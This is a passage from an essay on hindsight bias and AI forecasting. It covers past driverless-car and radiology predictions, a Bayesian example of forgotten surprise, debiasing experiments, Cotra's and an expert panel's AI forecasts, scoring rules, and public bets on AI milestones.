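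Some later promises came with conditions that are easy to leave out. In October 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, talked about his 12-year-old son, who would be old enough to drive in four years, but Fortune (2015) quoted him describing a goal, which is weaker than a forecast. That December Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Fortune (2015) that the technology was about two years away, but that regulators would need another year, and in some places five or more. He didn't mention regulators in his tweet the next month, reproduced in Fortune (2016).

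*Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) describes a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals, which would carry ride-hailing passengers before going on sale to the public. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, presented the plan in Silicon Valley, and *‘Driver Not Required’ by 2021, Ford Says* (Gritzinger, 2016) quotes his announcement. A month later, John Zimmer set out an even faster timetable for his ride-hailing company in *Lyft Co-Founder*. He also predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025 (Fortune, 2016).

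The table also includes a promise Musk made to investors in 2019 (Inverse, *Tesla Autonomy Day*) and a forecast by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia (Driverless Future, *Autonomous car forecasts*). In the table, a car counts as driverless if nobody inside is driving, even if remote staff can help it.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Brin, Google | "You can count on one hand the number of years" | 2017 | Public rides began in October 2020, in a suburb of Phoenix |
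| October 2015 | Urmson, Google | "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license" | About 2019 | Missed |
| December 2015 | Musk, Tesla | "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| January 2016 | Musk, Tesla | "summon should work anywhere connected by land & not blocked by borders" | Early 2018 | Missed |
| August 2016 | Fields, Ford | "mass-producing vehicles with full autonomy in five years" | 2021 | Missed |
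| September 2016 | Zimmer, Lyft | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" | 2021 | Missed |
| October 2017 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "It will take no more than four years to have fully autonomous cars" | 2021 | Arguably met in October 2020 |
| April 2019 | Musk, Tesla | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" | 2020 | None by the end of 2020 |

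Huang said only that such cars would be on the road, so a small service in one suburb may be enough to make him right. If he had said "in most cities", he would have been badly wrong.

### Doubts recorded at the time

Many people in the car industry disagreed with these dates. The Fortune article that quoted Urmson also reported that most car executives thought a commercial driverless car was at least ten years away. Leftlane News' *Musk*, a report on the two-year claim, put the consensus among established carmakers at 2025 to 2030. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025* noted that Zimmer's timetable was much more ambitious than those carmakers' timetables.

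By July 2018, carmakers had apparently moved closer to the optimists. The accounting firm BDO averaged companies' own predictions of when driverless cars would arrive, according to Robotics and Automation News' *New study by BDO shows when driverless cars will arrive* (2018). The average was 11 June 2021 for carmakers and March 2020 for ride-hailing companies and technology suppliers.

Others still disagreed. In March 2019 Cringely (2019) predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive that year and that legal liability would trouble their makers for years. He recalled that in the mid-1990s Caterpillar's lawyers had stopped it from selling a self-driving harvester. A month later, Transport Topics' *CEO Elon Musk Makes Self-Driving Technology Tesla’s Costly New Calling* called Musk's timeline for a million robotaxis "hugely ambitious", even for him.

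The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised the most detailed doubts. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He noted that a German team's van had driven itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway in 1987, at 90 kilometres an hour. In the thirty years since, he wrote, researchers had worked mostly on the driving and done little on picking people up, dropping them off or dealing with everyone else on the street. He thought that a technology which existed only as a prototype was still a long way from wide use, and that the true test of driverless taxis was whether their owners made money.

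### What a careful observer could have believed in 2016

At the end of 2016, an observer could have used the carmakers' range of 2025 to 2030 to estimate the chance that some company would have a driverless car ready for general use by the end of 2021. Suppose she took the range to mean a 50% chance of arrival in those six years, 25% before and 25% after. If she spread the early 25% evenly over the eight years from 2017 to 2024, her estimate would be about 16%.

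Google and Ford knew things about their own progress that she didn't, so she might also have given the optimists' dates a 50% chance of being right. Averaging the two estimates gives 33%. Anything from about 15% to 35% seems defensible, depending on the assumptions.

A forecaster in 2016 should have given a higher chance to a small public service in one easy place, which is what arrived in 2020. A Tesla driving itself from New York to Los Angeles within two years deserved perhaps 2 or 3%. Lyft co-founder John Zimmer's prediction that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides by 2021 also deserved a low probability, because it required the technology, a huge fleet and millions of willing passengers.

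An event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen. Fields was wrong to speak as if 2021 were certain, but Ford wasn't foolish to prepare for it. Anyone who now says the date was obviously impossible is claiming that the right probability in 2016 was close to zero, and needs an argument that people could have made then. The usual explanation today is that driving involves too many unusual situations. Brin's remark on construction zones shows that engineers already knew about this problem, though they didn't know how long it would take to solve.

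*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) contains the nearest thing to evidence of hindsight bias about driverless cars, short of a memory test. Brooks wrote that some of his predictions now looked like "of course", but had looked like "really, that long in the future?" in 2018. He had an interest in having been right, but this comment hardly flatters him, since people get little credit for predicting the obvious. Some of the change in how the predictions looked was reasonable, because people had three more years of evidence of slow progress.

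### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. On 1 September 2026 it began opening to passengers in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Two weeks later, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported a further expansion in California, Nashville and Orlando.

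Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* ("4 million trips per month?"; Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates by region, which total at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest regions, a third of them around San Francisco.

Ride figures are better for California, where companies report to a state regulator. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Brooks wrote in January 2021 that Waymo's aim for the end of 2020 had been 100 rides a week.

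Waymo's American competitors are far behind. General Motors closed its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, but Brooks judged in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the San Francisco service was still not really available to the public in mid-2026. He also wrote that all of Tesla's taxis had a human driver on board or in a car following behind.

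Much of what the executives promised has not happened. Nobody sells a car that can drive itself anywhere in any weather. Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and in August it had not yet begun driverless testing on Dallas freeways, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Denver will be the first city with frequent heavy snow where Waymo runs a public service through the winter.

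The cars also still depend on people. Remote staff can guide a car when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut on 20 December 2025 that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The cost of these helpers and of empty trips matters for Brooks's test of whether the owners make money. Nearly half the miles that Waymo drives in California carry no passenger.

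### How the verdict changes with the year

People's opinion of a prediction can change even after it has missed its deadline. By January 2021, 12 of the 21 industry predictions on a list Rodney Brooks had kept since 2017 had expired without coming true. Two years later he thought driverless taxis were "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*. In January 2024, after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* suggested that sceptics might feel "ultimately validated".

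A year later, Brooks wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" one he had not expected before 2032. Someone judging in January 2024 could reasonably have concluded that driverless taxis had failed, but by late 2026 it was clear that they had arrived later than predicted.

Brooks himself did not count Waymo's service, because of its remote helpers. The verdict on his 2018 predictions depends on whether one agrees.

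| What Brooks predicted | Not before | If remote help disqualifies a service | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | 2022 | Right | Right |
| Similar taxis over wider areas in 10 major cities | 2025 | Right | Right: Waymo went from 5 cities to 14 in 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Right so far | Right so far |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere, in one major city | 2032 | Right so far | Wrong by about eight years |

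Brooks had already ruled out remote operation in January 2019, before Waymo removed its drivers, when he wrote that a driverless service must have no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's remote staff give the car instructions but don't steer it, so it is arguable whether they operate it. In mid-2026 Brooks decided to allow services with remote help when grading his 50-city prediction, because the world had changed. If he applied that rule to the last row, he would have to mark himself wrong, unless he relied on his other complaint, that Waymo often doesn't stop exactly where he wants.

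The form of his predictions also helped him. A prediction of "no earlier than 2032" is wrong only if the event happens sooner, so he counts as right even if it never happens. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027. He marks this as correct, though their share in 2025 was below 8.5% and he admits he was much too optimistic.

Even Brooks's careful record contains an error. His original post and 2021 scorecard give 2022 for the first prediction, but his 2026 scorecard gives 2021, although he says he hasn't changed the text. The error doesn't change any verdict, but it is a reason to check the original post.

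The executives made several kinds of mistake. Brin was right that the public would ride in driverless cars, but his date was about three years too early. He was also right that the cars would be commercially available within a decade, if a taxi service counts. Musk was wrong about timing too, and about how much of the country the first systems could cover. Zimmer was wrong mainly about adoption, since working taxis in 14 cities have not stopped people from owning cars. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks thinks such mistakes are common because people switch between the speed of research and the much slower speed of deployment.

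None of these failures shows that driverless cars were impossible. One reader who commented on Brin's 2012 promise asked why anyone would fund something that "will never be as good as a human is". Another said there would be no adequate substitute for a skilled driver "for a long time". In 2018 both would have seemed wiser than Brin. The first comment looks much weaker now that Waymo gives over a million driverless rides a month, but the second still looks sensible.

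### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this prediction as missed. The number of American radiologists grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

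Hinton's advice was bad, because the shortage of radiologists would be worse if medical schools and hospitals had followed it. But his forecast was about how well machines would perform, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure. AI could read some scans better than a radiologist while hospitals still needed more radiologists, for example because they were taking more scans. Testing the forecast would require comparing the accuracy of radiologists and the best systems of 2021 on the same work. The Ledger instead examines whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and its main figure is itself a forecast that their number will grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055.

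The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) also lists Hinton's remark as a failure. It notes that AI assists radiologists but has not replaced them, which is fair but is again a point about jobs.

### How lists of failures mislead

The Archive begins with Herbert Simon's failed prediction about chess and continues through decades of promises about human-level machines. Its only categories are "falsified" and "open", so every prediction it has settled is a failure. It therefore doesn't show that forecasts of AI are always hype, which people often conclude from such cases.

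A list of only failed predictions can't show how often such predictions fail. If 100 people make predictions and 70 are right, the list will contain 30 failures. If only 10 are right, it will contain 90. The reader sees a failure rate of 100% either way. Listing only failures could also support the opposite lesson. Most failed forecasts about AI in mathematics underestimated the pace of progress, so a list of them would suggest that people always expect too little.

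The Archive also makes some entries look more like failed forecasts than they were. It includes Urmson's goal for his son, and it gives a deadline of 2021 to a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had said only that AI could probably automate tasks needing less than a second of thought "either now or in the near future". It has no category for a later forecast by Urmson that has held up so far. According to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected in 2019 that there would be a few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles within five years, service in a handful of cities within five to ten, and driverless cars everywhere in 30 to 50.

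Driverless Future is a better source because it collected its 26 forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Of these, 17 gave a date no later than 2021, six gave one between 2022 and 2025, and three gave later dates. In one of those three, an insurance executive predicted that truly autonomous cars would arrive on American roads between 2028 and 2032. But most of the forecasts, including three from Ford, came from companies with something to sell, and sceptics who expect nothing soon have little reason to say so publicly.

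To get a fair sample, researchers would have to choose forecasters before the outcome was known and ask them all the same questions. They would include engineers, carmakers, regulators and people with no stake in the outcome. Each forecaster would estimate the probability of success by several dates, such as 2020, 2025 and 2030, with separate estimates for a working car, a public service and mass adoption. The researchers would decide beforehand whether remote help was allowed. They would also need to ask about several unrelated technologies, because a single event can settle many forecasts at once, as the Navier–Stokes proof did.

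Such a sample would probably still show that technology executives were too optimistic about launch dates for driverless cars. But it would also include the car executives who, in 2015, expected the technology to be at least ten years away. Their forecast looks fairly good now, so a list of failures would leave it out.

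## How forgotten surprise affects the next forecast

Misjudging an old prediction matters most when it affects the next one, and Fischhoff thought hindsight bias had this effect. In a 1982 chapter that Yudkowsky quotes in *Hindsight bias* (2007), he argued that people test their beliefs about how the world works whenever they try to understand past events. If they underestimate how much the past surprised them, they give those beliefs "inordinately weak tests" and find little reason to change them. They then use the same beliefs to make their next forecast, and are often surprised again.

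Yudkowsky argues that we should judge a belief by how probable it made what later happened, and that hindsight bias leads us to overestimate that probability for our own beliefs.

### A forecaster who forgets being surprised

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a belief given evidence. It multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

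Suppose a forecaster, Ravi, gives an 80% chance that AI progress is slow and a 20% chance that it is fast. He thinks a jump such as a model doubling the record on a hard test within a year has a 2% chance if progress is slow and a 30% chance if it is fast. Before seeing any evidence, he should give the jump a 7.6% chance.

The jump happens. It was 15 times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, so the odds of fast against slow rise from 1:4 to 15:4. Ravi should now be 79% confident that progress is fast.

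But suppose he finds an explanation for the jump and comes to believe that it had a 25% chance of happening under slow progress all along. He would then think the jump was 1.2 times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, so his confidence in fast progress would rise only from 20% to 23%.

Someone then asks him how likely another jump of the same size is. If he remembered his surprise, he should answer about 24%, which is 79% of 30% plus 21% of 2%. If he forgot it but still gives new jumps a 2% chance under slow progress, he will answer about 8%. That is close to what he would have said before the first jump, so he has learned almost nothing from it.

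| How Ravi treats the first jump | Its chance under slow progress, as he now sees it | Chance he gives the next jump under slow progress | Confidence that progress is fast | Forecast for the next jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers his surprise | 2% | 2% | 79% | 24% |
| Re-judges the past only | 25% | 2% | 23% | 8% |
| Re-judges the past and changes his method to match | 25% | 25% | 23% | 26% |

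In the last row, Ravi also uses the 25% for new events, and his forecast is about as high as if he had remembered his surprise. Hindsight bias therefore lowers his forecast of the next jump only if he changes his judgment of the past without changing his forecasting method. That could easily happen if he forecasts by extending an old trend line, because a new explanation of the last jump doesn't change the line.

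Re-judging the past can be reasonable. Ravi might study the first jump and find that his 2% was too low, because slow progress often comes in bursts. But then he should expect more bursts. If he calls the last jump a normal part of slow progress and still gives the next one a 2% chance under slow progress, he contradicts himself, and other people can point this out without knowing what he remembers.

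Even a consistent Ravi may do badly on other questions. Suppose another advance has a 50% chance under fast progress and a 5% chance under slow progress. The Ravi who remembered his surprise would give it 41%, while the Ravi in the last row would give it 15%, because he still thinks progress is probably slow.

The example exaggerates the likely size of the bias. Moving from 2% to 25% multiplies the odds by about 16, while the average factor in Fischhoff's first experiments was 1.96 and the largest was 3.5. A bias of that size would slow Ravi's learning but not stop it. With the average factor, his 2% would become about 4%, his confidence in fast progress would reach 66% instead of 79%, and his next forecast would be 21% instead of 24%. With the largest factor, the forecast would be 17%.

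The harm also depends on which hypothesis's figure the bias inflates. If Ravi doubled both of his figures, to 4% and 60%, the jump would still be 15 times as likely under fast progress, and he would still end up at 79%. The bias does the most harm when it raises only the figure for the hypothesis that made the jump less likely, which is what a person attached to that hypothesis is likely to want.

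### From smaller remembered errors to overconfidence

Ravi could also remember his beliefs about slow and fast progress correctly but misremember his forecast, as Joan did with the olympiad medal. This wouldn't necessarily change the probability he gives the next jump, but he would think he had been a better forecaster than he was, and might become too sure of himself.

A careful forecaster might set the width of a range by looking at how far off earlier forecasts were. In the first pandemic experiment by Giroux and colleagues, people remembered their errors as less than half their actual size. Anyone who relied on those memories would make the next range less than half as wide as it should be.

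*Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance* (Biais and Weber, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which investors who forget how ignorant they were underestimate volatility, which is how widely prices tend to swing. In an experiment with 66 students at Mannheim University, hindsight bias lowered estimates of volatility. Biais and Weber also tested 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt and found that the more biased bankers performed worse, even after allowing for differences in experience and overconfidence. The result for the bankers is only a correlation, so some other trait, such as carelessness, could make a banker both forget old estimates and invest badly.

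Welsh, in *Overconfident in Hindsight*, found correlations of .33 to .40 between hindsight bias and three kinds of overconfidence: overrating one's own performance, overrating it compared with other people's, and giving ranges that are too narrow. Welsh argues that poor memory causes hindsight bias, which causes overconfidence because people remember being right more often than they were. The correlations fit that account, but they could also arise if people with poor memories were overconfident for some other reason.

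### Experiments that tried to change people's confidence

Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells in which people watched a video about a couple, learned that one partner had had an affair, and guessed which. People who were then told they had guessed correctly were more likely to report that they had paid close attention, had good evidence and had found the judgment easy. They also rated themselves as better at understanding other people in general.

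Learning that you guessed correctly between two people is a poor reason for such a high opinion of yourself, but it should make you a little more confident. The experiment can't separate that ordinary learning from the effect of a false memory. It also involved people who guessed correctly, whereas Ravi's problem is that he has forgotten being surprised.

The gambling research has a different weakness. According to Roese and Vohs, Petrocelli and Sherman used a procedure that encouraged hindsight bias about horse races, and it made people more confident and more willing to place similar bets. *A Dual-Process Account of Reactions to General and Specific Events* (Petrocelli, 2007) describes earlier experiments on the same question, which show what such a procedure may involve. In one, students bet play money on six races. Some watched videos of the races, and others saw only the finishing order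 and the payouts. Those who watched listed an average of 3.35 ways their bets could have turned out better, compared with 1.37 for the others.

How the students had learned the results also affected their confidence and their bets on a seventh race, although not every comparison came out as Petrocelli predicted. In a similar experiment with blackjack, people who received specific feedback bet more on a bonus game than people who heard only how they had done overall. These experiments show cause and effect, but Petrocelli varied how much detail people received, and they seem to have been encouraged by thinking "I could have won", which is quite different from "I knew it all along".

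Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, tested the usual claim more directly. He had 842 people practise a new task, choosing the larger of two mathematical expressions. One group chose and then learned the answer, another chose but never learned it, and a third saw the answer first and reported what they would have chosen. The third group showed clear hindsight bias, claiming more correct choices than the other groups had made.

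But their confidence about a coming test didn't rise. They finished practice more confident than the group that never saw the answers, but only because that group had lost confidence. A week later, the two groups' confidence no longer differed significantly. People had underrated themselves at this task from the start, and Silverstein suspects that hindsight might raise confidence in tasks where people don't underrate themselves. Still, his result is good evidence against the common assumption that hindsight bias always makes people overconfident.

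In his second study, with 199 students, those who saw the answers first had weaker emotional reactions to learning that they would have been right or wrong. Their confidence was also a less reliable indicator of whether their later answers were correct. Silverstein suggests that people have to feel wrong to recognise the feeling next time. If that applies to forecasting, a forecaster who forgets being surprised may be less able to recognise when a later forecast is likely to be wrong.

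*Never underestimate your opponent* (Danz, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that hindsight causes bad decisions. Participants saw how some of their competitors had performed in the past, then chose between entering a tournament and being paid for each piece of work. Those who also received after-the-fact information about the competitors' tasks overestimated their ability relative to others and valued tournament entry 19% more than participants without it. The extra entrants were mostly weak performers who should have stayed out.

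Someone who reads old AI forecasts after learning the results is in a similar position. The right answers look easy, so the forecasters who missed them look poor, and the reader may feel able to do better. But none of these experiments tested Fischhoff's full argument, because none checked whether people who forget a surprise make a worse forecast of the next similar event.

### Cotra's second underestimate

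Todd's comparison of several groups found that forecasts of AI progress have repeatedly been too low. Forgotten surprise doesn't explain the best-documented recent case. On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year, including one for METR's time horizon at 50% success. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours.

Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Extending that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The pace seemed to have picked up, so she raised her middle estimate to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

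Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these numbers already looked much too low. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 12 hours. She now guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

Cotra had her January forecast in front of her and called it an underestimate, so there is no sign that she had forgotten it. She changed her method as well as her view of the past. If she had only restarted the old trend from 12 hours, ten more months would have brought the time horizon to about 35 hours, still inside her January range. To reach 100 hours, it would have to double about every three months.

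Her account suggests that her forecast missed because she was cautious about departing from the trend. In January she had only weak evidence that progress had sped up, and a forecaster who abandons a seven-year trend after every good result will often be wrong. She sensibly adjusted her forecast partway toward faster progress, but the adjustment turned out to be too small.

### The panel's repeated question

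The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides a broader test because the same members answered the same question twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

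| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both 2025 and 2026. The share of these experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. They started lower than the experts and moved further, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

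The panel did update, but not by much. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. One point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so many of the 74% may still have changed their minds noticeably. Members also drew different lessons from the same nine months, since 11% became less impressed.

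A small shift in forecasts doesn't prove that people failed to learn. Anyone who had expected the year's advances had little reason to change their forecast. The question was also about AI's effect on society fourteen years later, which depends on much more than test scores. Only a test of members' memory of their own earlier forecasts could show whether forgotten surprise kept them from revising their forecasts more.

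The panel's short-term forecasts look more like Cotra's in January. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the old trend, if it also applied at this success rate, would have raised it to between 3.5 and 4 hours by then. METR added a result close to the experts' forecast before the survey closed. Like Cotra, the panel had stayed close to a long-run trend during a period of faster progress.

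### Other causes of repeated misses

A person with a perfect memory can be surprised repeatedly. Suppose Ravi had initially given fast progress a 1% chance instead of 20%. The jump should then raise his confidence in fast progress to only 13%, and he should give the next jump about a 6% chance. That is lower than the 8% from the forecaster who forgot his surprise, though Ravi has made no error of memory or arithmetic. You therefore can't tell from two low forecasts in a row whether a forecaster forgot his surprise or was very sure of slow progress to begin with.

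People may also remember a surprise but still update too little. Silverstein cites research in which people revised beliefs about their own abilities less than Bayes' rule required. If forecasters revise their beliefs about AI in the same way, they will keep erring in the same direction until the small revisions add up.

Forecasters may also learn too narrow a lesson. Yudkowsky gives the example of American aviation officials, who banned box-cutters from planes after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as if that weapon had been the whole problem. Roese and Vohs describe a related habit of settling on the first cause that comes to mind. A forecaster who attributed one AI advance to bigger models might watch only for bigger models, and be surprised when the next advance came from a better training method.

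Some forecasters recover from a miss, as Steinhardt did with his second forecast for the MATH benchmark, though he had his earlier numbers to learn from.

### Correcting too far

A forecaster who resolves never to be surprised again can overreact to jumps in test scores, which are often partly noise. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra didn't take the estimate literally. She gave more weight to the model's having solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and to reports of AI agents writing whole programs such as a compiler.

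The panel's forecast for hard programming problems is another example. GPT-5.2 soon beat it by solving five of the 15 problems. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the four leading models before it had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more than AI systems had already solved together, which is a good result but not a strong reason to revise every forecast.

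Such mistakes can take a long time to undo. Once Ravi is 79% confident in fast progress, a year without a jump should lower his confidence only to 73%, because a quiet year has a 70% chance of happening even when progress is fast. He would need about eight quiet years in a row to get back to 20%. If the first jump was a fault in the test, he would spend most of that time expecting too much progress.

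Ravi can guard against this by allowing for faulty tests before the result arrives. Suppose he thinks that, under slow progress, a small or leaky test has a 10% chance of showing a jump of this size. Seeing one should then raise his confidence in fast progress to 43%, not 79%. Both the 10% and the 25% that came from hindsight make slow progress look more plausible after the jump. But he chose the 10% for reasons he could give in advance, and he must use it again when the next score comes in.

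## Recorded predictions, public bets and capability thresholds

Warning Ravi about hindsight bias would probably not protect him from it. In a 1995 experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. The instructions said that the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of flooding was above 10%. Yudkowsky reports that 24% of the people who didn't know whether a flood had followed thought precautions were necessary, while 57% of those who knew about the flood called the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood and was told to avoid hindsight bias, but 56% of them still called the city negligent.

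### Explaining how things could have gone otherwise

A better-supported remedy is to have people explain how other outcomes could have happened. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study in which Arkes and colleagues gave physicians a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease. The physicians then learned which diagnosis was correct, and some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. Those who gave reasons showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

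The exercise probably works because it interrupts sense-making and makes people consider facts they had overlooked. Joan could try this with the olympiad medal. Epoch AI points out that the contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, which neither company's system solved. With a second hard problem, the systems might have solved four problems instead of five and missed gold.

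Asking people to list too many ways an event could have turned out differently can make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker gave 79 students a version of Fischhoff's Gurkha story. Students who read no ending put one side's chance of winning at 48%. Students who read that this side had won, and tried to ignore it, put the chance at 58%. Others first had to list either two or ten ways the losing side could have won. Those asked for two put the chance at 54%, and those asked for ten put it at 68%.

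The students asked for ten managed fewer than nine on average and found the task hard. They apparently concluded that the losers had few ways to win. The experiment is good evidence that asking for ten does harm. The drop from 58% to 54% among students asked for two is only weak evidence that asking for two helps, because chance could easily produce a drop that size in groups of about 20. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three alternatives at most, but the support for that number comes mainly from other studies.

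*Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003) reports a similar result for a college football game and the 2000 American presidential election. Listing twelve alternatives increased the bias, unless people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own ignorance of the subject. Most people know little about how AI companies train their models, so if they struggle to think of ways a project could have failed, their lack of knowledge may be the reason.

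### How a recorded prediction works

These exercises reduce hindsight bias but do not remove it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson said the obvious solution was to write forecasts down in advance. This works only if people look back at what they wrote, which the students in the Nixon study could not do.

A useful record starts with a probability and a date, such as Joan's 5% for olympiad gold by the end of 2025. She would also need resolution criteria that specify whether the AI has the same time limit as the students, whether it may use the internet, and how many attempts a company gets. She would then name a judge, preferably someone with no stake in the answer, and could score her prediction once the judge had ruled.

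The most common score is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Joan's score is (0.05 − 1)², or 0.90. If she used the 20% she remembers, she would get (0.20 − 1)², or 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

A score of 0.90 for one forecast doesn't make Joan a bad forecaster. Suppose she gave a 5% chance to each of twenty events, and one of them happened. Her average score would be 0.0475, which is very good. If she had said 20% each time to avoid looking foolish, her average would have been 0.07. Over many questions, forecasters get the best scores by reporting what they believe.

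Joan should also write down her reasons. Roese and Vohs cite evidence that people remember an earlier answer better if they thought about it more deeply when they gave it. Written reasons would also show whether she had expected the method that succeeded or had guessed the right number by luck.

### Preregistration and forecasts of unpublished results

Scientists use a similar precaution called preregistration, in which they publish a study's hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Blank and colleagues' survey of conference presenters suggested that preregistration may not change how obvious a result feels to researchers, but it does let readers compare the result with the prediction.

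Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, propose that historians also record predictions and check them later. Historians often guess what missing documents would show, and sometimes the documents turn up. Britain's National Archives, for example, withholds many government papers for twenty years. A historian could publish specific predictions about those papers, with a level of confidence and the reasons for each, and check them when the papers are released. Gill and colleagues also suggest that historians who disagree should agree in advance which documents would support each side.

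They also propose tournaments in which the organizers have already seen newly released documents and the participants have not. The participants' forecasts then show what experts would have expected without knowing the answer, as the uninformed group's answers do in the hypothetical design.

Researchers can also collect forecasts of a study's results before publishing it. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued for this in *Predict science to improve science* (2019). A reader who later calls the finding obvious can check whether specialists had predicted it. AI companies could do the same by asking outsiders to forecast a new model's scores before releasing them. Forecasters would need to know the test conditions, which companies don't always disclose. After the 2025 olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao said he wouldn't comment on AI results whose methods the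 companies had not disclosed beforehand, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). He pointed out that students' success rates would change greatly if they had several days per problem, or if their team leader could discard their bad answers.

### Five public bets on AI

A bet is a recorded prediction that someone else has a reason to check. The table gives the terms of five well-known ones.

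| Bettors | Made | What the second bettor needs | Stakes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer passes a long Turing test by the end of 2029 | $20,000, to charity | Deadline in 2029 |
| Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2021–22 | An AI wins olympiad gold in 2022–2025 | Reputation: 8% against 16% | Yudkowsky won in 2025 |
| Vitor, a blog reader, and Scott Alexander | June 2022 | An AI draws three of five described scenes by June 2025 | $100 each | Alexander won in 2025 |
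| Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett | January 2023 | An AI gets an A on five of six economics exams | $500 each | Deadline in January 2029 |
| Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage | December 2024 | AI can do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | $2,000 from Marcus, $20,000 from Brundage | Deadline in 2027 |

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so neither could claim afterwards to have expected it. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 "bit" of credit. Otherwise, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

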